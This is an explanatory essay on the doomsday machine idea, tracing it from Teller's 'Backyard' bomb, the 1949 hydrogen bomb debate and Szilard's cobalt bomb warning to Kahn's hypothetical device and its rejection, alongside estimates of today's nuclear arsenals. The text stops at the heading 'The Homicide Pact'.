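# The doomsday machine: from Cold War strategy to the nuclear arsenal as an extinction risk

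## What is a doomsday machine?

A doomsday machine is a weapon, or a system of weapons, able to kill all or nearly all people, including its owner, wherever it goes off. Armed forces spend heavily on aircraft and missiles to carry ordinary weapons to the enemy, but a doomsday machine can be buried at home. Since nothing has to lift it, it can be as large as its builders can make it.

The name goes back to 1960, when Herman Kahn described such a device in his book *On Thermonuclear War*. Kahn was a physicist who studied nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. Linda Hall Library's *Herman Kahn* (2022) calls the device a "stay-at-home" weapon. In Kahn's version, a computer would set it off. Most people know the idea from Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964). Kubrick took the name and the concept from Kahn, according to Daniel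 Ellsberg, a former colleague of Kahn's at RAND. In the film, the Soviet Union has installed a machine that will destroy all human life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. A rogue American commander sends a bomber, and its single bomb is enough to start the machine.

### Reach, place and trigger

The doomsday machine in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* kills everybody, operates from Soviet soil, and cannot be called off. Because the film presents these features together, the phrase "doomsday machine" now conflates three properties that don't always occur together. The first is *reach*, meaning that the effects extend to everyone, including the owner. The second is *independence of place*, meaning that the weapon works without being delivered to a target. The third is the *trigger*, which may be automatic or may wait for a human decision.

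A weapon can have reach without independence of place. Suppose that a large nuclear war would kill everyone, but only because soot from burning cities would darken and chill the planet (nuclear winter). The arsenal would have reach, but it would still depend on missiles and bombers to get warheads to cities. The opposite is also possible, at least in theory. A device that poisoned the northern hemisphere from its owner's territory would need no delivery, but it would leave people alive in the south.

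The trigger is also a separate matter. A landmine fires without anyone deciding that it should, but it may kill only one person. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, had vastly greater potential consequences but left the launch decision to a person. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes a system that would monitor for a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and, if it could not contact the leadership, pass launch authority to a lower-level official. Its weapons were missiles, which had to fly to their targets like any others.

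A machine that could kill everyone would not need a computer to trigger it. Kahn considered a doomsday machine that fired only on its owners' orders and thought it "still not controllable enough". In the passage reprinted in Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), he doubts that any Western government would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world. So at least one objection to the machine concerns its reach and applies even without an automatic trigger.

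Whether a single enormous bomb or the combined arsenals of the nuclear powers would count as a doomsday machine therefore depends on all three properties. Some systems may meet a property only partly. For example, a weapon might kill nearly everyone but not everyone, or an official might hold the final decision but have very little room to refuse.

### Bombs and deterrence

The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima in 1945 worked by fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and released about as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). Hydrogen bombs add fusion, the joining of light atoms, and the largest release many megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, yielded 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The largest nuclear explosion ever was the Soviet Tsar Bomba test of 1961, at 50 megatons. According to Wellerstein's *In Search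 of a Bigger Boom* (2012), the full-power version would have reached 100 megatons.

A bomb's energy is only a rough guide to how much it destroys, though. Wellerstein points out that a 50-megaton bomb is not very different in its effects from a 25-megaton one, because the effects spread through a volume. No bomb exploded so far has come near the reach of a doomsday machine. The Tsar Bomba went off over an Arctic island, and life continued in the rest of the world.

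Governments looked to such weapons mostly for deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening a response that would harm the actor more than the act would benefit them. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) sorts deterrence by what it is supposed to prevent: a direct attack on one's own country, some other extreme provocation, or lesser aggression that limited countermeasures can make unprofitable. A threat to end the world might make sense for deterring a direct attack but look absurd as an answer to a border incident.

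A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, and perhaps its leaders, before they can act. A *second strike* is retaliation with the forces that survive. *Mutual assured destruction* is the condition in which each of two enemies could suffer a first strike and still destroy the other, so neither gains by attacking first. But carrying out a nuclear threat would then be irrational, because the rival could retaliate, and Schwartz and Horowitz argue that such threats therefore lack credibility.

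Mutual assured destruction falls short of a doomsday machine in two ways. It involves two countries, and in principle everyone else could survive their destruction. It also requires two arsenals, whereas the owner of a doomsday machine could single-handedly kill both populations and everyone else.

*Launch on warning* means firing after sensors report an incoming attack but before it lands. Humans still make the decision, but they have very little time. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that Russia and the United States rely on two independent methods of detection before they authorise retaliation. China seems to be developing a similar capability. The US Department of Defense says that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

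### Extinction, collapse and existential risk

"The end of the world" can mean several things, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of another. *Extinction* is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover. *Civilisational collapse* is the loss of states, industry and large-scale trade, with survivors who might or might not rebuild. An *existential risk* is a risk of extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects.

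The differences are large even when the death tolls are similar. More than eight billion people are alive today. A war that killed 99 per cent of them would be by far the worst event in history, but it would leave more than 80 million survivors, perhaps without electricity, fertiliser or governments. This collapse would also be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors' descendants could never rebuild, even though human beings would go on living.

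Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, because it ends humanity's prospects. But an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, or even cause civilisation to collapse. A permanent tyranny that took power after a limited nuclear war would also qualify. A weapon might threaten to bring down civilisation with hardly any chance of killing everyone, so a reader could take the risk of collapse very seriously while doubting the risk of extinction.

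The words "all or nearly all" in the definition of a doomsday machine cover both human extinction and a catastrophe that leaves a few survivors. Kahn's imaginary device is an extinction weapon by definition, because he gave it the sole function of destroying all human life. Real weapons are not certain to do this, and evidence that a war would kill billions of people does not show that it would kill everyone.

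### The warheads that exist

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The table gives the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates of their holdings in January 2026 (SIPRI, 2026). Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage that the armed forces could deploy after some preparation, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantling.

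| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Russia and the United States own almost 86 per cent of the total, including nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert on ballistic missiles. France and Britain own most of the others on high alert. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, believe that China, by contrast, stores nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, though its arsenal is probably the fastest-growing in the world. The Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. That would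 still be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

Warhead counts may be less exact than they look. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at about 4,600 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think 4,400 is more likely. For China, Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's figure of more than 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to newly built silos. Governments are also disclosing less. In 2023 Russia and the United States stopped exchanging public data on their deployed long-range forces, and in early 2026 France announced that it would no longer publish the size of its arsenal.

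Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running count for the Federation of American Scientists, that warhead numbers reached their Cold War peak in 1986 at about 70,300, nearly six times the present total. They stress that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s and warn against comparing today's numbers with those of the 1950s, because modern forces are vastly more capable.

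The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use is rising. Military stockpiles held roughly 130 more warheads in January 2026 than SIPRI had estimated a year earlier. Deployed warheads rose by around 100, mainly because of a reassessment of Russian deployments and new deployments by China and India. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years.

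No treaty now limits the two largest arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. The higher deployed figures in the table do not by themselves show a breach. Kristensen and colleagues count weapons stored at bomber bases as deployed, so their numbers exceed the official treaty data, and their American figure also includes about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe.

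In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that Russia and the United States informally keep to New START's limits for another year. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States let the treaty lapse without answering. Donald Trump said he wanted a new and better treaty, and American officials complained that the old one did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons and that China's arsenal was growing unchecked. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said days later that Russia would respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

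The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps to limit arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), the association's December editorial, reports that the United States had still not opened arms control negotiations with either country.

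## Where did the idea of a bomb that need not be delivered come from?

The earliest trace of the idea is a list of imaginary nuclear weapons that the physicist Edward Teller kept on his office blackboard at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. For the last and largest weapon, he gave the method of delivery as "Backyard". Wellerstein quotes the explanation that the bomb would probably kill everyone on Earth, so "there was no use carting it anywhere". The story comes from a footnote in *The Los Alamos Primer*, the 1992 book of notes from the introductory lectures that Teller's colleague Robert Serber gave at the laboratory in April 1943.

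Serber's footnote appeared half a century after the event, and Teller may have been joking, but scientists at Los Alamos did expect enormous bombs. In October 1944 James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior wartime science administrator, reported that a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", should explode with the force of 100 million tons of TNT. In their history of the hydrogen bomb debate, *In Any Light*, Galison and Bernstein (1989) found no sign that any scientist at Los Alamos voiced moral or strategic doubts about studying such a weapon during the war. The one scare about the end of the world concerned an accident. Teller's first rough calculations suggested that the bomb might ignite light elements in the Earth's crust, but better calculations in 1942 removed the fear.

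The Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands* argues that almost nobody at first connected atomic bombs with human extinction, and that this changed because of a nuclear test in the Pacific. Physicists began to make the connection earlier, in a secret report of October 1949.

### A weapon without a limit

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the US Atomic Energy Commission, responded by proposing an effort on the hydrogen bomb as large as the one that had produced the atomic bomb. The commission asked its scientific advisers about the proposal, and they met in Washington from 28 to 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos.

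The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported that once scientists had learned to ignite a hydrogen bomb, its power would have no limit "except that imposed by requirements of delivery". An aircraft can lift only so much weight, but the members wrote that a bomb transported by ship would not have even that limit. Teller's "Backyard" extends this reasoning to a bomb that doesn't travel at all.

All eight members present opposed an all-out programme, but only six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the bomb unconditionally. The six were alarmed that radioactivity from a few such bombs might have global effects, and warned that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide".

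In a separate annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi reasoned that a hydrogen bomb was worth having only if it was 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Such a bomb would destroy 150 to 1,000 square miles or more, an area far larger than any military target, so whoever used it would be choosing to wipe out a population. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and argued that, because there was no limit to how destructive it could become, its very existence and even the knowledge of how to build it were "a danger to humanity as a whole".

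The claim about the bomb's existence goes much further than the rest. A government could agree that using the bomb would be monstrous and still keep one as a threat. Fermi and Rabi ruled out that compromise, because once people knew how to make the weapon, someone could always make a bigger one. They treated the possibility of a bomb that could endanger everyone as a reason to stop, but they didn't estimate how big it would have to be or explain why any government would want one that size.

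Fermi and Rabi had also changed their minds overnight. According to the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, Fermi thought on Saturday that the country had to explore and build the bomb, and could decide separately whether to use it. Rabi expected the government to go ahead. By Sunday both wanted all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought that existing instruments would probably detect any test by a country that cheated. Galison and Bernstein point out an inconsistency: making the pledge conditional implied that the United States would need the bomb if the Soviets built one, yet Fermi and Rabi also wrote that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. None of the eight explained why they had supported slow work on the Super since 1947 and then turned against it just as others wanted to speed it up.

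Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked the moral argument against the hydrogen bomb in a letter to President Truman. He saw no moral difference between one big explosion and many smaller ones that did equal or greater damage. If one Super could scorch 1,000 square miles, so could 143 atomic bombs. This was a good answer to anyone who thought a hydrogen bomb was morally worse than atomic bombs that did the same damage, but it didn't address the worry about a weapon with no upper limit. McMahon wanted to show that the Super was no worse than a stockpile of atomic bombs, but his argument also implies that a large enough stockpile is as bad as a Super.

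The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the government that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the weapon. The commissioners split three to two against developing it. They conceded in their report, reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not settle the question themselves. Truman announced on 31 January 1950 that the work would go ahead.

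The annex that Oppenheimer had signed was used against him in 1954, when the commission held hearings on whether he was a security risk. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes his questioner reading out the annex's statement that a super bomb "should never be produced". Oppenheimer had just said that the committee's opposition could not have been permanent and unqualified, but he then agreed that the annex opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort.

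### Szilard's broadcast

The public knew nothing of the annexes in 1950, and Truman had not explained what a hydrogen bomb could do. On 12 February, Albert Einstein warned that success in building one would bring the "annihilation of any life on earth" within technical reach. On 26 February, four scientists discussed the bomb on a national radio programme, *The University of Chicago Round Table*. The pamphlet of the broadcast, *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950), includes Einstein's statement. One of the four, the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard, had helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy in 1939. Szilard thought the public needed correct information because newspapers had printed some false claims.

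The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) reprinted the discussion in April. Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos, warned that enough hydrogen bombs could poison the air and make life impossible. Szilard agreed, but thought this would take a very large number of ordinary hydrogen bombs. He was more worried about bombs deliberately altered to produce far more radioactivity. Their dust would spread around the world and settle over several years, and he calculated that it could kill everyone. Szilard wanted Americans to move out of their coastal cities as a defence against blast, but he said that dispersal would not help at all against radioactivity.

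Harrison Brown, a chemist who had worked on the wartime plutonium project, asked whether a country could use radioactivity to kill its enemy's population and spare its own. Szilard replied that this would take far fewer bombs than killing everyone, but that it would be hard to get the radioactivity to the right place. If the bombs were too big to deliver, a government might be tempted to let the wind carry the dust, but nobody knew whether the wind would blow the right way. Killing everyone would not be cheaper, but it required no such control because the dust could go anywhere. Brown concluded that it would be "easier to kill all people in the world than just a part of them", and Szilard agreed.

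Earlier in the discussion, Szilard had asked who would want to kill everybody on Earth, and had answered with a hypothetical war in which the United States is about to defeat the Soviet Union after ten years of fighting. The Soviet leaders announce that if the Americans invade Europe or drop atomic bombs on them, they will set off their hydrogen bombs and kill everybody. Szilard doubted that the Americans could go forward. The threat would make the losing side "invincible". The United States could do the same if it were losing, so neither country could ever push a war to complete victory.

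In response to this story, Brown asked whether any nation would rather kill everyone on Earth than accept defeat. Szilard said he didn't know whether the Russians or the Americans would, but both might threaten it, and he asked who would risk ignoring the threat. By his reasoning, a side doesn't have to prove it would carry out the threat, as long as the other side can't be sure it wouldn't. He didn't say how much doubt would be enough, a problem that strategists later tried to solve with game theory. His story also leaves the decision to human leaders, who could change their minds at the last moment, rather than to a computer.

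### "Oracles of annihilation"

The story became more exaggerated as it spread. NZPA's *Power of New Bomb*, a New Zealand press agency's report from New York, said that one hydrogen bomb could kill everyone in the world. Szilard, however, had calculated a total amount of radioactivity, which Brown had described as coming from one large explosion or a series of smaller ones.

Lilienthal, who had just left the Atomic Energy Commission, denounced the four scientists in a speech on 1 March. He called people who predicted the end of the world "oracles of annihilation" and said their "new cult of doom" spread only hopelessness and helplessness, which helped the Communists. He also complained that they might have given the Russians ideas. He dismissed talk of evacuating some 30 million people from the big eastern cities as "highly intellectual nonsense", since he said everyone knew it was impossible.

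Szilard replied in the *New York Herald Tribune* three days later. He pointed out that Lilienthal had accused the scientists only of saying something frightening, not of saying anything untrue. Szilard agreed that nobody should shout "fire" in a theatre to help people find a hidden exit. But if the house really was on fire, he was against keeping it secret for fear of scaring the occupants. He added that governments would be most tempted to build highly radioactive bombs if they found large hydrogen bombs hard to deliver to particular targets.

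Szilard had the stronger argument, at least on the public's right to know. The General Advisory Committee had recommended a public statement explaining the scale and general nature of the destruction. Lilienthal knew this because the committee had addressed its report to him. Lilienthal had also opposed the hydrogen bomb in private and telephoned Conant to congratulate him on the committee's advice. But Szilard didn't show in his reply that his calculation was right.

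Other physicists doubted that radioactivity from bombs could kill everyone. Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria* (1950) reported their objections without naming the physicists. They said that nobody knew exactly how much continued radiation it took to kill a person, or whether doctors would find a way to prevent or treat the damage. They also argued that winds blow in every direction on a given day, and that a radioactive cloud spread over a whole continent would thin out until it was almost harmless. They accepted that enough bombs could raise the radioactivity of the entire atmosphere, but thought that killing everyone would take an improbably large amount of material.

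The point about winds counts mainly against Brown, who had claimed on an earlier programme that radioactivity could sweep across the whole of the United States or the Soviet Union. Szilard had admitted that nobody could count on the wind to carry radioactivity to a particular country, and his worldwide version didn't need it to. Dilution is a more serious problem for him, because spreading the dust over the whole planet makes it weaker everywhere. His case therefore depended on whether anyone could make enough of it. Robert Bacher, a former atomic energy commissioner, took a middle position in Engineering and Science's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). He accepted that some of the frightening statements described real physical possibilities, but thought them too improbable to deserve serious consideration at the time.

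James Arnold, a chemist at the University of Chicago, examined the feasibility of such a weapon in the Bulletin that October. According to a newspaper account, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, Arnold believed it might be possible to make a bomb that would kill nearly everyone, at a minimum cost of between $4 billion and $40 billion, in perhaps five or ten years. The burden was so great that he saw no "immediate danger" of anyone trying. But Szilard had guessed in the broadcast that an arms race would soon cost the United States $40 billion a year in defence measures, so a superpower could have afforded even Arnold's highest figure.

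Arnold doubted, however, that such a bomb could kill everyone, despite the headline about the end of all life on Earth. On his account, Szilard was roughly right about the scale of the killing but probably wrong about extinction. Arnold still found it "an ominous circumstance" that existing technology came so close to a practicable method of self-destruction.

The weapon became known as the cobalt bomb. There is no firm evidence that anyone has built or tested one, but it frightened people throughout the 1950s. Smith calls that period "the doomsday decade" in *Doomsday Men*, a history of superweapons in science and fiction. Smith thinks Szilard meant the idea as a dramatic warning about the arms race, and credits him with helping to inspire the machine in *Dr. Strangelove*.

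### Sundial

The Castle tests in the spring of 1954 showed that the United States could make deliverable hydrogen bombs of 10 to 15 megatons. In July, the directors of its weapons work reported to the General Advisory Committee, which Rabi now chaired. Norris Bradbury, the head of Los Alamos, thought the question of large bombs was settled. He saw little need for anything more if the country could routinely make easily deliverable three-megaton warheads, and he wanted new designs only at the small end of the range.

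Teller came from Livermore, the rival laboratory he had lobbied the government to create. Livermore's hydrogen bomb had failed in the Castle tests, and the commission had cancelled another of its designs. He too argued for smaller weapons, but he also told the committee about "the possibility of much bigger bangs". *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) reports that Livermore was working on two designs, Gnomon at 1,000 megatons and Sundial at 10,000. Sundial would have been almost 700 times as powerful as the largest bomb the United States had ever tested.

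After Teller left, Walter Whitman said the thought of a 10,000-megaton weapon had shocked him, because it would "contaminate the earth". James Fisk wondered how much of Livermore's effort was going into it. Rabi thought the talk was an "advertising stunt" and that the committee shouldn't take it too seriously. A scientist who had known Teller well later told Wellerstein that Teller was doubtless serious about the idea until he became enthusiastic about something else.

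Livermore went on working on at least Gnomon for several years, and had produced at least 40 reports on it by March 1955. The laboratory planned to test a prototype in the Pacific in 1956, but never did. Wellerstein obtained some of the reports through a freedom of information request in 2015 and found that officials had blacked out nearly every word except the dates and numbers. Most of what Teller told the committee also remains classified, and the names Gnomon and Sundial are legible on only one known copy of the minutes.

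Sundial may be the closest that any government laboratory came to Teller's "Backyard", but the public record doesn't show that it would have killed everyone. A 1963 study suggested that a 10,000-megaton bomb exploded at high altitude could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, about the size of France. Fire alone would not reach the whole world. Only radioactivity or some effect on the atmosphere could do that, and Whitman's remark about contamination was a reaction recorded in the minutes, with no published calculation to support it. Sundial's yield is not conclusive either, since by 1960 the American stockpile held about twice as many megatons, divided among thousands of weapons.

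### Why very large bombs lost favour

The main military objection to very large bombs was that they wasted energy. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of the bomb's energy. Bethe had explained on the radio in 1950 that a thousand times the power gives ten times the range and a hundred times the area. By Wellerstein's figures, a 10-megaton bomb can do moderate damage out to 9.4 miles, and a 100-megaton bomb out to 20.3 miles. The larger bomb has ten times the energy but covers less than five times the area. It also weighs roughly ten times as much, so it is far harder to put on an aircraft or missile. Several smaller bombs will destroy more and are easier to carry.

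Fallout was another problem. In 1958 the US Air Force's chief of staff asked for a study of bombs between 100 and 1,000 megatons. His staff concluded that a 1,000-megaton weapon might be feasible but was not desirable, because its lethal radioactivity might not stay inside the enemy's borders and it might be impractical even to test. In April 1959 the Air Force Council put off taking a position. Szilard had imagined that a losing government would value a weapon whose effects spread everywhere, but Air Force planners saw that spread as a defect because they wanted to destroy an enemy and survive.

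Governments worried about their reputations as well. In 1957 Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, made a 60-megaton bomb a top priority. Thomas Murray, an atomic energy commissioner, asked President Eisenhower whether such a weapon was consistent with moral law. The resulting study advised against developing the bomb, largely because it would attract bad publicity at home and abroad. Officials concluded, much as McMahon had, that large weapons were morally no different from any others capable of mass destruction.

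Interest in very large bombs revived after the Soviet Tsar Bomba test of 1961. Some American officials believed they would be better at destroying deep bunkers, and in March 1963 the Pentagon formally asked for one that a B-52 bomber could carry. But later that year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They could still test underground, but no practical hole could contain a 50-megaton explosion. Both countries turned to smaller warheads, which let them put several on one missile or send them to sea in submarines.

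## Why did Herman Kahn describe a Doomsday Machine, and why did he reject it?

Kahn came to nuclear strategy from work on the hydrogen bomb. According to Edmund Levin's *Nuclear Philosopher* (Washington Examiner, 2005), Kahn's first job at RAND, in 1947, was to assist Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, but he decided that he wasn't in their league as a physicist. He turned to studying how a country could use such weapons, or avoid using them, and lectured on this to officers and analysts in three-day briefings. *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of those briefings.

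Kahn and his RAND colleagues opposed massive retaliation, the Eisenhower administration's policy of threatening an all-out nuclear strike in response to a Soviet attack or any other serious provocation. Kahn told a group of bomber officers that they didn't have war plans, they had "wargasms". He used the Doomsday Machine to show that this kind of thinking led to an absurd conclusion. If the way to prevent war is to make its results as terrible and certain as possible, then the best deterrent is a machine that automatically kills everyone. Kahn described the machine in detail because he expected his audience to recoil from it and then ask what was wrong with the reasoning behind it.

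### Three types of deterrence

Kahn distinguished three types of deterrence, and the Doomsday Machine performs very differently on each. Type I is meant to deter a direct attack, Type II other extreme provocations, such as a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, and Type III lesser aggression.

A threat that works for one type of deterrence may be useless for another. If the Soviet Union had already destroyed American cities, Soviet leaders could easily believe that the United States would retaliate. But if they had only invaded West Germany, a U.S. nuclear strike would invite the destruction of American cities that were still standing. In a 1960 magazine article, Kahn imagined a new Berlin crisis in which the United States had a first-rate Type I Deterrent and little else. American negotiators would hint at doing something very violent, but they would be afraid to be specific, because no specific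 threat would be credible.

### The $10 billion device

Kahn asked his readers to suppose that for about $10 billion the United States could build a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. It would be buried out of an enemy's reach, perhaps thousands of feet underground, and connected to a computer. Hundreds of sensors across the country would send data to the computer, which would set off the device if they detected, say, five nuclear explosions over the United States.

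Kahn called the machine hypothetical and "almost caricatured", but its price falls within the range of $4 billion to $40 billion that James Arnold had estimated in 1950 for a bomb that might kill nearly everyone. Unlike the machine in Kubrick's film, Kahn's would leave some room for an accident or a single rogue bomber, because it would take five explosions to trigger it.

Kahn wrote that, barring coding errors, the Doomsday Machine would seem to be the "ideal" Type I Deterrent. If the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered an attack, he would die along with his population. In *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (Kahn, 1960), an essay that follows the book closely, Kahn stressed Khrushchev's own death because most deterrents kill populations but not the decision-makers.

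Kahn's second device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, was meant to prevent invasions and smaller provocations as well. Its owners would keep its computer well informed about world affairs and publish a "Soviet Criminal Code" listing in detail everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do. The machine would destroy the world if the Soviets broke any of these rules. Kahn remarked that logicians, and some supposedly practical men, might think this solved every problem of deterrence, since the Soviets wouldn't dare to violate the code.

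But the Soviets would rush to build a machine and publish a code too. The two codes would be incompatible, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a Doomsday Machine. Building one would also be a grave provocation. Many people would consider it the worst thing a country could do short of attacking, and some would consider it worse than an attack because the machine might kill so many more people.

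Even if the United States published first and the Soviets gave way, the machine would need rules that covered every border incident and ambiguous manoeuvre. Kahn thought nobody could write such rules. The first time the computer applied one differently from how the Soviet government understood it, everyone would die. This objection is strongest for Type III situations, but Kahn thought even some Type I and Type II cases might be hard to define unambiguously.

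### Six tests of a deterrent

Kahn listed six features that a deterrent should have. He thought both versions of the Doomsday Machine would probably beat any existing or proposed weapon on the first five.

| A deterrent should be | Kahn's verdict on the Doomsday Machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | Nearly invulnerable, simple enough to rely on, and free of human hesitation |
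| Persuasive | Even the most simple-minded could understand it |
| Cheap | Probably cheap beside existing spending on weapons |
| Not accident-prone | Safer than large, dispersed missile and bomber forces, but still not safe enough |
| Controllable | Fails |

Kahn used "inexorable" to mean that nothing could stop the response once an attack had come. Ordinary retaliation requires many complicated parts to work together almost perfectly in the strange conditions after a nuclear attack, and people who are still willing to go through with it. In a passage from *Public Nuclear Strategy 50 Years Later* (2010), John Wohlstetter's collection of extracts from Kahn's books, Kahn points out that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge could not undo the damage. A computer would not reconsider, and an enemy couldn't talk it out of firing.

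Kahn thought that an accidental or unauthorised firing was less likely with a Doomsday Machine than with the American forces of the time. The machine would have very few buttons, so its builders could see where trouble might start and take precautions. The American forces had thousands of people handling weapons on submarines, in missile silos and on airborne bombers. The chance of an accident with the machine would still be too high to accept, given the consequences.

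The sixth feature, control, matters if deterrence fails. The machine maximises the chance that deterrence will work, but Kahn insisted that "one must still examine the consequences of a failure". If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people too automatically, with no opportunity for anyone to intervene. Kahn also rejected a version that gave human leaders the final decision, because it would still kill as many people.

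Kahn objected to the number of people a Doomsday Machine would kill. He thought the United States and its allies were reluctantly prepared to contemplate 100 to 200 million immediate deaths if deterrence failed, about five times the deaths in the Second World War by his figures. The world then had three billion people. A Doomsday Machine would kill all of them, 15 times as many as an ordinary nuclear war that killed 200 million. It would therefore have to make war less than one-fifteenth as likely just to reduce the expected number of deaths, even without counting the people who would never be born.

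Kahn didn't present this as a calculation, and he thought governments would balk well before this point. He wrote that even people who expected deterrence to work might hesitate over a more reliable system that multiplied the possible deaths by ten. If the choice were explicit, he argued, the West would seriously consider weaker deterrents whose failure would be less catastrophic. It would even consider a dangerous degree of unilateral disarmament if there were no other acceptable option.

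But in a weapons briefing that covered only the first five features, the Doomsday Machine might look better than any alternative. Kahn concluded that either some of the weapons people were seriously proposing were also unacceptable, or the usual way of talking about weapons was wrong, and "very likely both". The main point of the exercise is that a strategist who asks only how to make deterrence more reliable has no way to rule out the Doomsday Machine.

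### Would anyone buy one?

Kahn was at first wary of discussing the idea because he feared that an overenthusiastic colonel would issue a formal requirement for the device. After two years of briefings, he reported that almost everyone rejected it. Senior officers thought it looked unprofessional, and Kahn joked that it threatened them with a fourth armed service. Senior civilians liked it even less. Kahn thought that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, than buy a Doomsday Machine.

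The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible. Kahn found this "disquieting" and wondered if it reflected a gap in technical education. He was reassured that a project costing billions would have to pass a thorough review of its budget and operation.

This is weak evidence, because an official risks nothing by rejecting an imaginary weapon in a lecture. Kahn also argued more generally that both superpowers were status quo powers, meaning that they had too much to lose to gamble everything. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union also had a lot and expected to get much more without running excessive risks.

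Leo Szilard's hypothetical war of 1950 looks like a counterexample, since a superpower about to lose a war is no longer satisfied with the status quo. Kahn agreed that a country in a crisis might desperately wish it had a Doomsday Machine. But the crisis would be over before the country could design and build one, and he thought a government was less likely to keep a half-finished machine on standby than to build a complete one. His answer works only as long as the machine remains slow to build.

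Kahn was less confident about other countries. Many scientists expected Doomsday Machines to become clearly feasible and much cheaper. He thought that in one to three decades, a country might be rich and technically advanced but still desperate or ambitious enough to gamble, as Germany had been in 1933. He named China as the leading possibility.

Kahn thought such a country was more likely to use the machine as protection while it attacked its neighbours than to threaten to end the world unless it got its way. If the United States interfered, the country could destroy two or three American cities, confident that nobody would dare to launch an all-out attack in return. Kahn also imagined gradual blackmail, in which a country cooled the Earth by five degrees a year through a process that only it could reverse. He wanted arms control to prevent these dangers, and thought the United States and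 the Soviet Union clearly shared that interest.

China got nuclear weapons in 1964, but it is not known to have a Doomsday Machine. Wohlstetter concedes that China "turned out better" than Kahn feared, and thinks Iran, Pakistan and North Korea fit the description instead.

Kahn allowed one exception to his rule about numbers of deaths. The West might buy forces that could kill one or two billion people if someone used them in a totally irrational way, as long as no plausible way of operating them would do anything similar. A government could therefore keep a very large arsenal and deny that it was a Doomsday Machine. The denial would depend on its war plans and on whether anyone had correctly predicted their effects. Kahn knew that many people believed irresponsible leaders had already bought "the equivalent of Doomsday Machines", but he disagreed. Ellsberg, who later applied the name to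 the existing arsenals, recalls that in 1961 Kahn was sure that neither superpower had built such a system or would do so.

### The Homicide Pact

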